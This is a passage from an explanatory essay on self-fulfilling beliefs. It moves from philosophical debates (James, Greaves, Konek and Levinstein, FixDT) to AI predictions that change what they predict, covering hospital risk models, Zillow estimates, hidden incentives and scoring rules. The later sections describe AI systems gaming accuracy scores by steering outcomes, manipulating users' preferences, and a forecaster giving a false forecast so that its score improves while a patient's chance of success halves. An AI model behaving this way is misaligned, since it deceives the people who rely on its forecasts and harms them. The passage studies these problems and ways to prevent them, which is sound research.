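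According to Fybish and Susnjak, the philosopher Donal Khosrowi distinguishes people who welcome such effects when they do good from people who want to model the reactions and cancel them out. Neither view satisfies him. If forecasters choose their numbers for their effects, people may stop believing the forecasts, which would then prevent nothing. But a hospital that adjusted its readmission model only for accuracy would give up its reason for having the model. It would do better to judge that model by how many patients stay well, and the mortality model by comparing its predictions with what happens to similar patients whose treatment continues.

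## What to believe when believing makes it true

In *The Sentiment of Rationality*, the American philosopher William James imagined a climber who has the same problem as Timothy on his plank, but with more at stake. The climber can get off the mountain only by making a dangerous leap. He has never tried one like it, so he has no evidence that he can do it. If he trusts himself, his confidence steadies his feet and he lands. If he doubts himself, he hesitates until he is tired and trembling, then jumps in despair and falls.

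James suggested that the climber might hesitate because he had just read *The Ethics of Belief*, an 1877 essay by the English mathematician William Clifford. Clifford held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. He described a shipowner who stifles his doubts about an old ship, sends it to sea full of emigrants and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford thought the man would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to trust it on the evidence he had.

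Unlike the shipowner's confidence, which could not strengthen his ship, the climber's confidence helps him make the jump. James pointed out that the climber will be right whether he expects to live or to die, but is far better off expecting to live. Clifford could agree that confidence would be useful without counting its usefulness as evidence. Someone offered a fortune to believe that the Moon is made of cheese would also have a practical reason to believe it, but no evidence. It is harder to say what the climber should believe if he only wants to believe the truth.

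### Choosing a credence for its accuracy

In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), the philosopher Hilary Greaves made up several cases to test an answer drawn from *accuracy-first epistemology*. This view holds that accuracy is what fundamentally makes credences good, and that rules of rational belief are good because they help people achieve it. Konek and Levinstein defend the view in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* and work through three of her cases. They measure inaccuracy by squared error, so a credence of 0.8 has an error of 0.04 if the belief is true and 0.64 if it is false.

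If accuracy is the goal, it seems natural to choose a credence by comparing what would happen with each option, as one would choose a route to work. Greaves's cases show the results of choosing this way when a credence affects the facts.

In *Leap*, a tidier version of James's story, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. With a credence of 0.7, his chance is 0.7. Every credence therefore matches the chance it produces. But some have a lower expected error than others. If Bob's credence is *x*, his expected squared error is

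*x*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *x*)*x*² = *x*(1 − *x*)

This is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5, 0.21 at 0.7, and 0 at a credence of 0 or 1. If Bob chose his credence only for its accuracy, he would make himself certain, but he would be just as willing to be certain of falling as of landing.

In the *Promotion* example, Alice's boss is insecure and prefers people who lack confidence, and Alice cannot hide how confident she is. Her chance of promotion is 1 − *x*, where *x* is her credence that she will get it. If she is 0.8 sure, her chance is 0.2. Only a credence of 0.5 matches the chance it produces. That credence also has the lowest expected error, so Alice should choose 0.5 whether she aims to match the chance or to be accurate.

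In *Imps*, they lead to different ones. Emily can see a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is *x*, each of the ten will come out with a chance of 1 − 0.5*x*. Suppose she believes her eyes and has a credence of 1. Each of the ten then has an even chance of coming out, so her best credence for each is 0.5. Her error is 0 for the child on the grass and 0.25 for each of the ten, or 2.5 in total.

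Suppose she somehow convinces herself that the grass is empty. All ten children will then come out, and if she is certain that they will, her total error is 1, which comes from denying that there is a child on the grass. Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe. With this measure of error, taking the bribe lowers her total error whenever there are more than four children in the summerhouse. The threshold may differ for other measures, but Konek and Levinstein accept that one can build a similar case for any of them.

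Hardly anyone thinks it would be rational for Emily to deny what she can plainly see. Greaves therefore argued that accuracy-first epistemology does not fit our ordinary idea of rational belief.

### Judging the belief or the act of adopting it

Konek and Levinstein reply that we should judge adopting a credence differently from having one. Adopting a credence is an act, so we judge it by its consequences. If Emily cares only about accuracy, taking the bribe is the best thing she can do. Having a credence is a state, which we judge by how well it fits the world as it is, and by that standard her credence of 0 is terrible.

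Konek and Levinstein take the idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list has butter on it and he puts margarine in his basket, the mistake is in what he did, and he cannot correct it by changing the list. If the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in her notes. Konek and Levinstein think credences are like the detective's notes. She could make the notes accurate by swapping the margarine for butter while he wasn't looking, but that would not make her a better observer.

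Konek and Levinstein's test is whether a person, given her evidence, should regard some other set of credences as more accurate than her own. Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. She knows there is a child on the grass and that the ten others will come out, so she knows that a credence of 1 in all eleven claims would have no error, while her own credences have an error of 1. She therefore fails the test. Switching to those credences would raise her expected error to 5, because once she believed there was a child on the grass, each of the ten others would have only an even chance of coming out. But the test concerns how well her credences fit the facts, not what she would gain by changing them.

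On this test, Emily must believe that there is a child on the grass, Alice must have a credence of 0.5, and Bob may have any credence at all. To reach the verdict on Emily, Konek and Levinstein need an additional rule that she should estimate accuracy from the chances she knows, even if her credences disagree with them. Without this rule, someone who is certain that the grass is empty might see nothing wrong with her own credences. They admit that the rule would fail if she were rewarded for having false credences about the chances themselves.

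Sometimes no credence passes. Suppose Alice's boss will certainly promote her if her credence that she will be promoted is below 0.5, and certainly won't otherwise. Whatever her credence, she can see that a different one would fit the facts better, as with the forecasts in the road closure example. Konek and Levinstein accept that she is irrational whatever she does, and blame her situation. Calling her irrational seems harsh, since we usually criticise people's reasoning only when they could have reasoned better.

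A more serious objection to Konek and Levinstein's test is that it gives up the original aim. If rules of belief are good because they lead to accuracy, it is odd for them to forbid the most accurate option available. Konek and Levinstein reply by comparing two ways to give a partner a present she wants. You can find out what she likes and buy it, or you can buy her socks and slip her a pill that makes her want them. The pill may work more reliably, but it matches her wants and the present in the wrong way. They add that building a particle collider would make people's credences about physics more accurate, yet nobody reasons badly by not building one.

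Marxen, in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, is not persuaded. He imagines a car trader choosing between a new car and a used one with the same market value. The new one will lose value as soon as he acquires it. The trader cares only about what the car is worth, not why it is worth that much, but he would be foolish to ignore the drop. Similarly, even if a credence is good only because it is accurate, someone who wants accuracy should consider how adopting it will affect the facts.

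Marxen's objection is right about anyone who is trying to have accurate credences by any available means. Konek and Levinstein can avoid it only by saying that rational belief has a narrower aim, which is to fit one's credences to the facts. This aim explains our judgement about Emily well, but it weakens the claim that accuracy is all that matters.

### Toothbrushes and burgers

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who thinks we should choose credences with their effects in mind, gives a reason to set aside the case of Emily's mind-reading children. He thinks people judge credences by whether they fit the evidence, a rule of thumb that is easy to use and nearly always right. On his view, this rule fails only in bizarre cases like Emily's, so our intuition about her is a poor guide.

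Marxen answers that self-fulfilling beliefs are common. In his main example, a student named Sony has to do unpleasant preparation for a mathematics course. If he becomes highly confident that he will do badly, he won't be able to make himself prepare, and so he will do badly. His past record gives him an even chance of avoiding such pessimism. A credence of 0.5 that he will do badly seems reasonable, and its expected error is 0.25. But if he were certain of doing badly, he almost certainly would, and his expected error would be close to 0. So on a theory that people should choose the most accurate credence, Sony should be certain that he will do badly.

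He would then also have to be nearly certain, for example, that his average mark will suffer and his parents will be annoyed. Marxen's other examples are also ordinary. Someone who was sure he would never use his new toothbrush again would throw it away, and so never use it again. A man who was sure he was taking his partner to a burger restaurant with a very long wait would order in advance, and then they would go.

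The philosopher James Joyce suggests a restriction that solves Emily's case but not Sony's. On his view, a more accurate set of credences counts against a person's current ones only if it would still look best to her after she adopted it. Emily's bribe fails this condition, because after taking it she would see that a credence of 1 in all eleven claims was better. But if Sony became certain that he would do badly, he almost certainly would, so he would have no reason to change his mind.

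Konek and Levinstein's test has a milder version of this problem. It would allow Sony's credence of 0.5, but it would apparently also allow him to be nearly certain of failure, since the chance of failure would then match his credence.

Being sure of failure would harm him, but that may not be the only reason it seems wrong. Marxen has a case in which the belief would do almost no harm. Suppose you would shout across the room to warn your partner if you were certain that there was about to be a loud noise. Your certainty would then cause a loud noise, but it still seems irrational to be certain of it for no other reason. That intuition may be about how you would arrive at the belief, rather than about the belief once you have it, because nothing you heard before you shouted suggested that a noise was coming.

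### Whether we may believe what we like

Philosophers have had a similar argument about full belief, which is simply taking something to be true. David Velleman, who was mainly interested in people's beliefs about their own actions, thought that self-fulfilling beliefs give people an *epistemic freedom* to believe what suits them. Suppose a woman will walk home if she believes she will walk, and will take the bus if she believes she will take the bus. Either belief would be true if she held it, so on Velleman's view she may choose the one she prefers.

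Antill (2018), in *Epistemic freedom revisited*, argues that this confuses acquiring a true belief with believing what is true. The two usually go together. If you look out of the window and see rain, you learn both that it is raining and that you would be right if you believed it. A self-fulfilling belief can separate them. Tal and Silva, in *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact*, quote Antill's main example, in which an eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if you believe that you will be a millionaire. Suppose you have no other way to get rich. You know that you would be right whether you believed you would be a millionaire or believed you would not, but this doesn't tell you which will happen.

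Antill thinks anyone considering whether to believe something has to ask whether it is true. The billionaire's offer has no bearing on that question, so it cannot be a reason for the belief. He concludes that believing it for the money is both wrong and impossible. He adds that the freedom Velleman describes is much more radical than the familiar idea that reasonable people can disagree about the same evidence, because it would allow one person, following one rule on one body of evidence, to believe either something or its opposite. In later work with Nishi Shah, Velleman describes the aim of belief as believing something only if it is true, which fits Antill's side better than it fits Velleman's earlier argument.

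The drawback of Antill's view is that evidence may not help until the person has formed a belief. Tal and Silva mention an example from the philosopher Morten Dahlback in which a demon who never lies says he will read your mind, then make a coin land heads if you believe it will land heads and tails if you believe it will land tails. You could look forever without finding evidence that favours heads. In the billionaire's case there is some evidence, but it is discouraging, because you do not yet believe that you will be a millionaire and you won't be one unless you do.

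Tal and Silva compare this with beliefs that make themselves false. In an example from Roy Sorensen, a student passes if and only if he studies, and he studies if and only if he is not sure that he will pass. If he becomes sure of passing, he will fail. Earl Conee advises withholding belief in such cases, even if the evidence then shows that the claim is true, because nobody should accept a claim he knows would become false if he accepted it. He sees nothing irrational in declining to accept a claim, even if one knows that declining makes it true.

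Conee's approach allows the effects of holding a belief to count against it. Tal and Silva consider extending it to self-fulfilling beliefs by letting people start with whatever attitude their evidence supports, then move to a stable one as soon as the first one changes the evidence. They see a serious drawback, which is that people would sometimes have to adopt beliefs they must immediately abandon. They argue that anyone willing to accept this might as well keep the simpler rule of believing what the evidence supports.

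### Adding a disjunct

In *Closing the Case on Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, Marxen argues against the principle that it is rational to believe a claim if it is likely to be true when you believe it. He argues that this conflicts with another principle, that if a claim is rational to believe, so is any claim formed by adding "or" and a second claim to it. For example, if it is rational to believe that the train is late, it is rational to believe that the train is late or the clock is fast.

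The billionaire example illustrates the conflict. Suppose she pays only for the exact belief "I will be a millionaire". That claim is likely if you believe it, so the first principle makes it rational to believe. By the second principle, it is also rational to believe "I will be a millionaire or it will snow here in July". But if you believed only this longer claim, she would not pay you, and the claim would almost certainly be false. It is strange that the longer claim is worse to believe, since it is true whenever the shorter one is.

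Marxen gives up the first principle. He concludes that rationality guides people to the *belief-independent* truth, not to acquiring true beliefs. In *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, he also argues that the first principle causes trouble for the connection between what it is rational to believe and what it is rational to do. *Self-Fulfilling Beliefs* (Silva, 2023) disagrees, arguing that at least some self-fulfilling beliefs are rational without strong evidence, and that this is compatible with the principle about adding a disjunct.

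One possible reply to the example is that the principle is about what people can infer from beliefs they already have. If you already believed that you would be a millionaire, you would be paid for believing it, and the longer claim would be likely too. Only someone who tried to believe the longer claim by itself would go wrong. This reply seems fair, but it doesn't explain why you could start by believing the shorter claim, so Antill's objection to that still stands.

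Muralidharan (2021) takes a position close to Marxen's. He argues that standards of rational belief don't apply to self-fulfilling beliefs, because those standards are for tracking mind-independent truths. He adds that forming a self-fulfilling belief feels different from forming other beliefs and relates differently to evidence. Requiring mind-independence seems to exclude too much, since a woman can be right or wrong about what she dreamt last night, even though the dream depended on her mind. Marxen's term "belief-independent" is closer to Price's rule that a fact should be independent of the belief about that very fact. But if standards of rational belief apply only to such facts, they give the climber little guidance on whether to believe he will land.

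### Choosing among the fixed points

Fixed-point decision theory, or *FixDT*, lets people choose what to believe, but only among credences that would be correct if they held them. Abram Demski, who studies the theory of AI agents, described it in a November 2023 post that appears in LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*. He began with stories in which magic works only for people who believe in it. Someone who started with a settled credence would be stuck, because she would already believe in the magic or doubt it.

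In FixDT, what Demski calls a belief is therefore a rule for going from one set of credences to another. He writes it as *b*. If *p* is the credences an agent might hold, *b*(*p*) is the credences that would be correct if it held them. For rain, *b*(*p*) might be 0.3 whatever *p* is. For Bob's leap, *b*(*p*) = *p*, and for Alice's promotion, *b*(*p*) = 1 − *p*. The agent then follows two rules:

- Its credences must be a fixed point, so that *b*(*p*) = *p*.
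- If there are several fixed points, it chooses the one with the best expected results for what it wants.

Alice has to choose 0.5, however much she wants the promotion. Bob can choose any credence, so he should be certain that he will land. Emily has to admit that there is a child on the grass. Under FixDT, then, Clifford is right that wanting something is never a reason to hold credences that contradict one's own view of the world, but James is right when that view leaves more than one possibility open.

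Demski usually assumes that *b* is continuous, which guarantees at least one fixed point. The boss whose decision flips at 0.5 breaks this assumption, so the agent would have to treat the sudden change as a very steep slope.

FixDT can also treat actions as self-fulfilling beliefs, a kind of belief that interested Velleman. Suppose engineers wire a robot so that its motor turns on whenever its credence that the motor will turn on is above 0.75. The motor runs if the robot is certain that it will run, and stays off if the robot is certain that it will stay off. The robot can move by choosing between these fixed points. It does not need a separate list of possible actions, because an action is an event that depends on the robot's credences.

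### Learning which beliefs would work

The robot still has to find out which events depend on its credences. Demski thinks this is the main difficulty, because an agent sees only what happens under the credences it actually holds. Suppose Bob practises his leap over a ditch, where failing will only get him wet. The true rule is that his chance equals his credence. On a pessimistic rival theory, his chance is only half his credence. If Bob accepts the pessimistic theory, his only fixed point is 0, because no other number equals half of itself, so he expects to fail, and he does. The true rule also predicts failure at a credence of 0, so no number of falls gives him evidence against the pessimistic theory.

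Even a slight suspicion that the gloomy theory is true can trap Bob at a credence of 0. If he gives the true rule a weight of 99 percent and the gloomy theory 1 percent, the combined prediction is 0.995 times his credence, which equals his credence only at 0. Real examples are rarely this sensitive to a small suspicion. Greaves's case is unusual because every credence is a fixed point under the true rule, and nothing draws Bob towards or away from any of them.

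An agent can learn a fixed point more easily if it is stable, as the one for the calm growers was, because adjusting to the results then brings the agent closer to it. If the fixed point is unstable, adjusting moves the agent further away. Suppose an event has a chance of 0.5 when the agent's credence is 0.5, and any departure of the credence from 0.5 moves the chance three times as far in the same direction, up to the limits of 0 and 1. An agent with a credence of 0.51 will find that the event happens 53 percent of the time. If it keeps changing its credence to match the results, the chance becomes 0.59, then 0.77, then 1. Moving only halfway towards each result, which solved the economist's problem with the nervous growers, would only slow this down.

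The best fixed point may be unstable. Demski imagines a news channel that reports how many banks are likely to suffer runs. When more than one forecast would be accurate, the channel chooses the one with the fewest runs. But low forecasts are unstable, and each week there are about 5 percent more runs than the channel predicted. The honest response is to raise the next forecast, which causes more runs. The executives could tell their reporters to publish figures 10 percent lower than they believe, but those figures would no longer be honest forecasts, and viewers who noticed might add the 10 percent back.

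People who learn from experience always miss some good options because they never try them, as one reply points out. But an agent can often try an unfamiliar action while keeping an open mind about the result. In FixDT, it can try a different credence only if it already expects that credence to be correct. Experimenting with any other credence breaks the first rule.

### Where the sides part

People can agree about every chance in these cases and still disagree about what to believe. One dispute is whether knowing that a claim would be true if you believed it gives you any reason to think it is true. Velleman thought it gave you permission to believe the claim, while Antill and Marxen deny this. Another is whether to judge a credence by the results of adopting it or by how well it fits the facts once adopted. People also disagree about whether you may choose the credence that suits you when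 several would fit. Demski lets you choose, while Konek and Levinstein's test merely allows all of those credences.

Timothy's plank shows that these differences matter even without mind readers or demons. In the earlier figures, his chance of crossing was 0.4 if he was full of doubt and 0.9 if he was nearly certain. Suppose the chance rises evenly with his credence *x*, so that it equals 0.4 + 0.5*x*. The only fixed point is 0.8. Konek and Levinstein's test and FixDT both require him to have that credence, which gives him an expected squared error of 0.16.

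If Timothy chose the credence with the lowest expected error, he would be certain, because his expected error would then be only 0.1. James would probably tell him to be certain too, for the simpler reason that it would raise his chance of staying dry from 0.8 to 0.9. Marxen might instead ask how often people like Timothy get across, and whether he tends to lose his nerve. FixDT would rule out certainty because Timothy would know that his real chance was only 0.9, so he would have to give up some safety to keep his credence in line with his chance.

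## Whether an AI's predictions change the world it models

An AI system's predictions, like an economist's, can change what they predict if people read them or a machine acts on them. This is true whether or not the system believes anything in the way a person does. Researchers who speak of a system's "belief" can mean only an estimate that it reports or acts on.

An AI's prediction can change the world only if it affects what a person or machine does. Suppose a hospital computer calculates a patient's chance of dying and stores the number in a file that no person or other program ever reads. That number cannot affect the patient. But if the computer uses it to decide who gets the next intensive care bed, it may affect whether she lives, even if no person ever sees it.

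### Patients flagged as hopeless

Suppose a model flags 100 patients as unlikely to survive, of whom 40 will die if doctors treat them and 70 will die if they don't. The hospital has always treated everyone, but it now stops treating flagged patients, to spare them treatment that looks pointless. Deaths among them rise from 40 to 70, and the 30 extra deaths make the model appear more accurate, because its flag is now correct for 70 percent of these patients instead of 40 percent.

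Researchers often judge such a model by its *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose the hospital also has 100 unflagged patients, whom it treats throughout, and 20 of them die. When it stops treating the flagged patients, the AUC rises from 0.62 to 0.75, which the hospital could easily mistake for an improvement.

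Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that using a prediction model to decide treatment can harm patients without lowering the model's AUC, a measure of how well it separates good outcomes from bad. They considered a hospital that used to treat everyone and now treats only patients whose predicted prospects are good enough. If the treatment helps every kind of patient, those who still get it do as well as before and the others do worse, so the two groups become easier to tell apart and the AUC cannot fall. The proof holds however accurate the model was at first, so a good record on past patients does not make a model safe to use.

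Their main example is radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. A hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it gives radiotherapy only to those the model predicts will live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore treats the patients who benefit least, and the others die sooner, as the model predicted.

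A helpful model can appear to get worse. Suppose the hospital in the first example had been treating nobody, then used the flag to decide whom to treat. Deaths among flagged patients would fall from 70 to 40, and the AUC would fall from 0.75 to 0.62. A hospital that looked only at the AUC might stop using a model that had saved 30 lives.

Checking the model's calibration does detect the change, at least at first. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, 40 percent of the patients for whom it predicts a 40 percent risk of death do die. If the model predicted a 40 percent risk for the flagged patients, it was calibrated while they were getting treatment, but it is no longer calibrated once 70 of them die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has made no difference to patients. Either the hospital treats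 them as it did before, or the treatment it changed had no effect.

Hospitals often respond to poor calibration by retraining the model. From the new records, it would learn to give flagged patients a 70 percent risk, which is correct as long as nobody treats them. The model would then be performatively stable, and hospitals would no longer have poor calibration as a warning sign, but the extra deaths would continue.

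*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose chance of survival, as predicted by a model, is at least 10 percent. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9 percent chance, so he does not get ECMO, and he dies. After several years of such decisions, the hospital retrains the model, which now gives patients like him no chance. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital's records cannot show whether it would now save such patients.

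These examples are hypothetical. The proof assumes that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one and that the model divides patients by a single yes-or-no feature. In a preprint of the paper, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) simulated many combinations of risks and treatment effects and found that some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme effects. This makes the danger plausible, but it doesn't show how often real hospitals harm patients this way. Some doctors do use predictions to withhold treatment. For example, they use the Manchester score for a type of lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects.

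### Estimates that move house prices

The best field evidence comes from the housing market. The American property website Zillow publishes estimates of home values, called *Zestimates*. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, report that Zillow produces them for 104 million homes. Sellers can see these estimates before choosing an asking price, and Zillow then uses asking prices and sale prices to update them.

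Homes with high Zestimates would sell for more even if the estimates had no effect on prices, because a good estimate is higher for a more valuable home. To isolate the effect of the estimates, Fu and colleagues used three occasions in 2019 when Zillow changed its algorithm, which made many estimates jump although the homes had not changed. In data from Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, a Zestimate that was 1 percent higher before a home went on sale raised the asking price by 0.733 percent. Among homes with the same asking price, a 1 percent higher Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.081 percent.

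If these figures also hold for larger changes, overestimating a $400,000 home by 10 percent would add about $29,000 to the asking price. With the asking price unchanged, it would add about $3,200 to the sale price. The method assumes that buyers and sellers did not happen to change their own valuations in the same way when Zillow changed its algorithm. That seems reasonable for sudden updates that nobody outside the company expected. Yu (2020), which used 120,482 sales around Philadelphia, also found that sale prices responded to outside shocks to the Zestimate.

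Zillow values each home partly by the prices of similar homes nearby, so one mistake could in principle spread. But Fu and colleagues' simulations suggest that errors fade, because each step passes on only part of the error. In a hypothetical case where half the error carried over each time, a 10 percent error would shrink to less than 1 percent after four rounds. Averaging over several homes also lets some errors cancel out. Fu and colleagues then compared areas where prices were unusually high or low just after the United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020, and found that the gaps closed within a few months.

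In 2022 Zillow claimed that its home-value estimates, called Zestimates, had a typical error of 1.9 percent for homes on the market and 6.9 percent for other homes. Zillow knows the asking price of a home on the market, which presumably explains much of the difference. But the seller may have based that price on an earlier Zestimate, so some of the apparent accuracy may come from the Zestimate's influence on the price.

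This influence can be useful. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* concludes that Zillow's estimates benefit both buyers and sellers on average, mainly because sellers who are more certain of their home's value can wait for a better offer. The study covers 4,027 properties in Pittsburgh, according to the Rotman School of Management. INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow's Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* puts the average gain at 4.36 percent of sellers' profit and 5.94 percent of buyers' surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would have paid and the price. But Zestimates are less accurate in poorer neighbourhoods, so richer ones may benefit more.

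How much people use such predictions varies greatly between fields. Fu and colleagues found that home sellers respond strongly to estimates that anyone can look up, whereas Balcarcel and colleagues say that few health systems have adopted intensive care models. The influence of predictions is therefore best documented for house prices, although the worst examples involve hospitals.

### Testing for influence in advance

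Researchers measured the effects of Zillow's algorithm after the company had put it into use. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes testing whether predictions influence outcomes before anyone trains a model. Researchers would assign predictions at random, as in the classroom experiments on teachers' expectations, let people respond, and compare the outcomes.

For a yes-or-no outcome with a chance of *a* after one prediction and *b* after the other, they estimate that each group must contain at least

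3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²]

cases. The 3.84 comes from the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance. If the chances are 0.7 and 0.4, as for the flagged patients, the formula gives 22 cases. If they are 0.42 and 0.40, it gives about 4,650. Even then, the test would miss the effect about half the time, because the formula gives the size at which an average result only just reaches significance. Roughly twice as many cases would be needed to find the effect four times out of five.

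The test also assumes that a prediction affects everyone in the same way. If predictions helped half the patients and harmed the other half equally, the test might detect no effect. And no hospital should withdraw treatment from random patients to find out whether predictions matter. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest giving the model to some randomly chosen hospitals or medical teams and comparing their patients' outcomes with those elsewhere. Such trials measure what matters to patients, but they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

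### Whether training for accuracy rewards steering

Zillow's algorithm can move prices without aiming to. A different worry is that training a system to be accurate might teach it to make the world easier to predict. Abram Demski, who later developed FixDT, wrote about this in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story he posted on LessWrong in October 2019. In the story, a company is building a machine to predict everything, from the weather to politics. An intern points out that once everyone relies on the machine, its predictions will affect what happens.

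Whether training would encourage an AI to make predictions that influence people depends on the method. A system that learns only from old records cannot change them, so training does not reward it for influencing people. If its owners retrain it on new records, it may settle on a stable forecast, but retraining does not reward it for favoring outcomes that are easier to predict.

Choosing between systems by their performance in use is riskier. In the earlier lending example, forecasting that 83 percent of risky applicants would default gave the bank a lower expected error than the correct forecast of 75 percent. Suppose the bank tried the two forecasts in different branches and kept the one with the smaller error. With enough customers, it would keep the 83 percent forecast, even though nobody at the bank wanted more defaults and the model had no plan to cause them.

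David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied such *hidden incentives* in 2020. In one test, a program repeatedly chose between a slightly larger reward now and a better position at the next step. They wanted its choices to depend only on the immediate reward. But an outer layer of training, which compared versions of the program over longer periods and copied the more successful ones, could teach it to give up immediate reward for later gains. In a simulated recommendation service, the extra layer also led programs to improve their scores by changing which users they had and what those users liked.

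One of their remedies was to keep moving each program between several copies of its environment, so that it did not benefit from changes it had made. That is easy in a simulation, but a system that forecasts a country's inflation can't be moved between copies of the economy. These experiments show that some training methods can lead programs to act on an incentive to change the data. They don't show that any forecasting system in public use has done so, and Demski's machine, which influences the whole world, remains a thought experiment.

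### When honesty costs points

A *proper scoring rule*, such as squared error, scores predictions so that honest forecasters get the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. If the chance of rain is 0.3 whatever anyone says, forecasting 0.3 gives the lowest expected squared error. The lending example shows that an honest forecast can miss the best expected score when people react to it.

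Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) investigated whether a different scoring rule could restore the reward for honesty. They proved that if a forecast has only limited influence on the outcome of a yes-or-no question, one can design a rule whose best-scoring forecast is as close as one likes to a correct one. No rule can do this in general for questions with three or more possible outcomes.

A rule with an exponential in it shows how this is possible for yes-or-no questions. If *f* is the forecast and *y* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the forecaster gets

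e^(*Kf*) × [1 + *K*(*y* − *f*)]

points, where *K* is a positive number that sets how steep the rule is. If the chance of the event is fixed, honesty earns the most on average. If a change in the forecast moves the chance by a fraction *s* of that change, the best-scoring forecast is *s*/*K* away from the chance it produces. In the lending example *s* is 0.2, so with *K* = 20 the gap is only 0.01. Squared error gave a gap of about 0.06.

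Such steep rules give a forecaster little reason to distort her forecast, but a very strong reason to make the event more likely in some other way. With *K* = 20, an honest forecaster expects about 55 points for an event with a chance of 0.2, but nearly 9 million for one with a chance of 0.8. The rule is therefore safe only if she has no way to influence the outcome except through her forecast.

These results describe a forecaster who knows how people will react and seeks the highest expected score. A trained AI system may do neither. Although the mathematics shows what a scoring rule rewards, only experiments can show whether a particular system learns to pursue that reward.

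### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which is scored only on answers that could not have influenced anyone. A random device hides some answers before anyone can read them, and the system is later scored by comparing those answers with what happened. It gets no score for the answers people read, so it gains nothing by steering its readers.

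This would give the forecaster in the road closure example a correct forecast to make. If nobody reads the forecast, the council leaves the mountain road open and an accident is certain, so the best forecast is 1. When the council does read that forecast, it closes the road and prevents the accident. The forecast then looks wrong, but the system loses no points for it.

The drawback is that the council would not see some warnings. If the device hid one answer in 20, a thousand storms would provide only about 50 scores, and each would come from a storm in which the council had no warning and an accident happened. Hiding fewer answers would prevent more accidents but provide fewer scores to learn from.

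A counterfactual oracle also predicts only what would happen if nobody read its answer. But a driver choosing a route wants to know how long the journey will take after other drivers have seen the same advice. Using many similar systems creates a further difficulty, because people may read one system's answer while another's stays hidden, and the second system could then gain from the first's influence. Armstrong's proposal rests mainly on argument, and ensuring that a hidden answer had no influence would be hard in practice.

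A counterfactual oracle would not protect the flagged patients either. If it were honest, it would predict that 40 percent of them will die, because that is the death rate when the hospital treats everyone as usual. Doctors could still take this as a reason to stop treatment, and then 70 percent would die. The system would have had no incentive to cause those deaths, but its forecast would have left out what the doctors most needed to know, which is how many of these patients die without treatment.

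### A forecast for each response

The doctors needed to know that the flagged patients had a 40 percent risk of death with treatment and a 70 percent risk without it, so treatment would save 30 lives in every hundred. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend forecasting both risks, which medical researchers call *prediction under intervention*.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, worked out when conditional forecasts remove the problem of a forecast that changes its target. A *conditional forecast* gives a separate prediction for each way people might respond, like the girl's chances of graduating with and without help in the school example. If those responses are the only way the forecast can affect the outcome, it has a correct answer that doesn't depend on what the forecaster publishes. In the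 road closure example, the forecaster can correctly say that an accident is certain if the road is open and impossible if it is closed, whatever the council then does.

It can be hard to include every route by which a forecast affects an outcome. Suppose a patient hears that her risk of death is 40 percent even with treatment, becomes discouraged and stops eating properly. The forecast has then affected her chances of survival without changing her treatment. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may be hard to justify in practice.

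As with the school, the numbers are also hard to estimate if the hospital has always treated everyone. If it treated only some patients, its doctors may have chosen them for reasons that the records leave out, such as how frail they looked. Fybish and Susnjak point out a similar gap in lending records, which may include only approved loans. If a bank wrongly rejects someone, it never finds out that she would have repaid.

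This gap also gives a forecaster an opportunity to mislead. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example with two possible actions, such as two treatments. Treatment A has a 0.5 chance of success and B has 0.25, and the doctor will choose whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the doctor chooses A, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives A a chance of 0.2, the doctor chooses B. The forecast for B is correct, nobody tests the forecast for A, and the expected squared error is about 0.19. The forecaster gets a better score because B's result is easier to predict, but the patient's chance of success has halved.

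Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this sort of problem in general, even when each conditional forecast has a correct answer. They discuss several ways around it:

- The doctor could sometimes choose a treatment at random, so that every forecast has a chance of being tested, and give more weight to the results of rarely chosen treatments. This makes lying about A costly, but some patients get the worse treatment.
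- The forecaster's score could depend on the gap between each forecast and how often that treatment succeeds, leaving out how unpredictable the results are. The forecaster would no longer gain by steering the doctor to B. But a false forecast for A would not lose anything either if the doctor never chose A.
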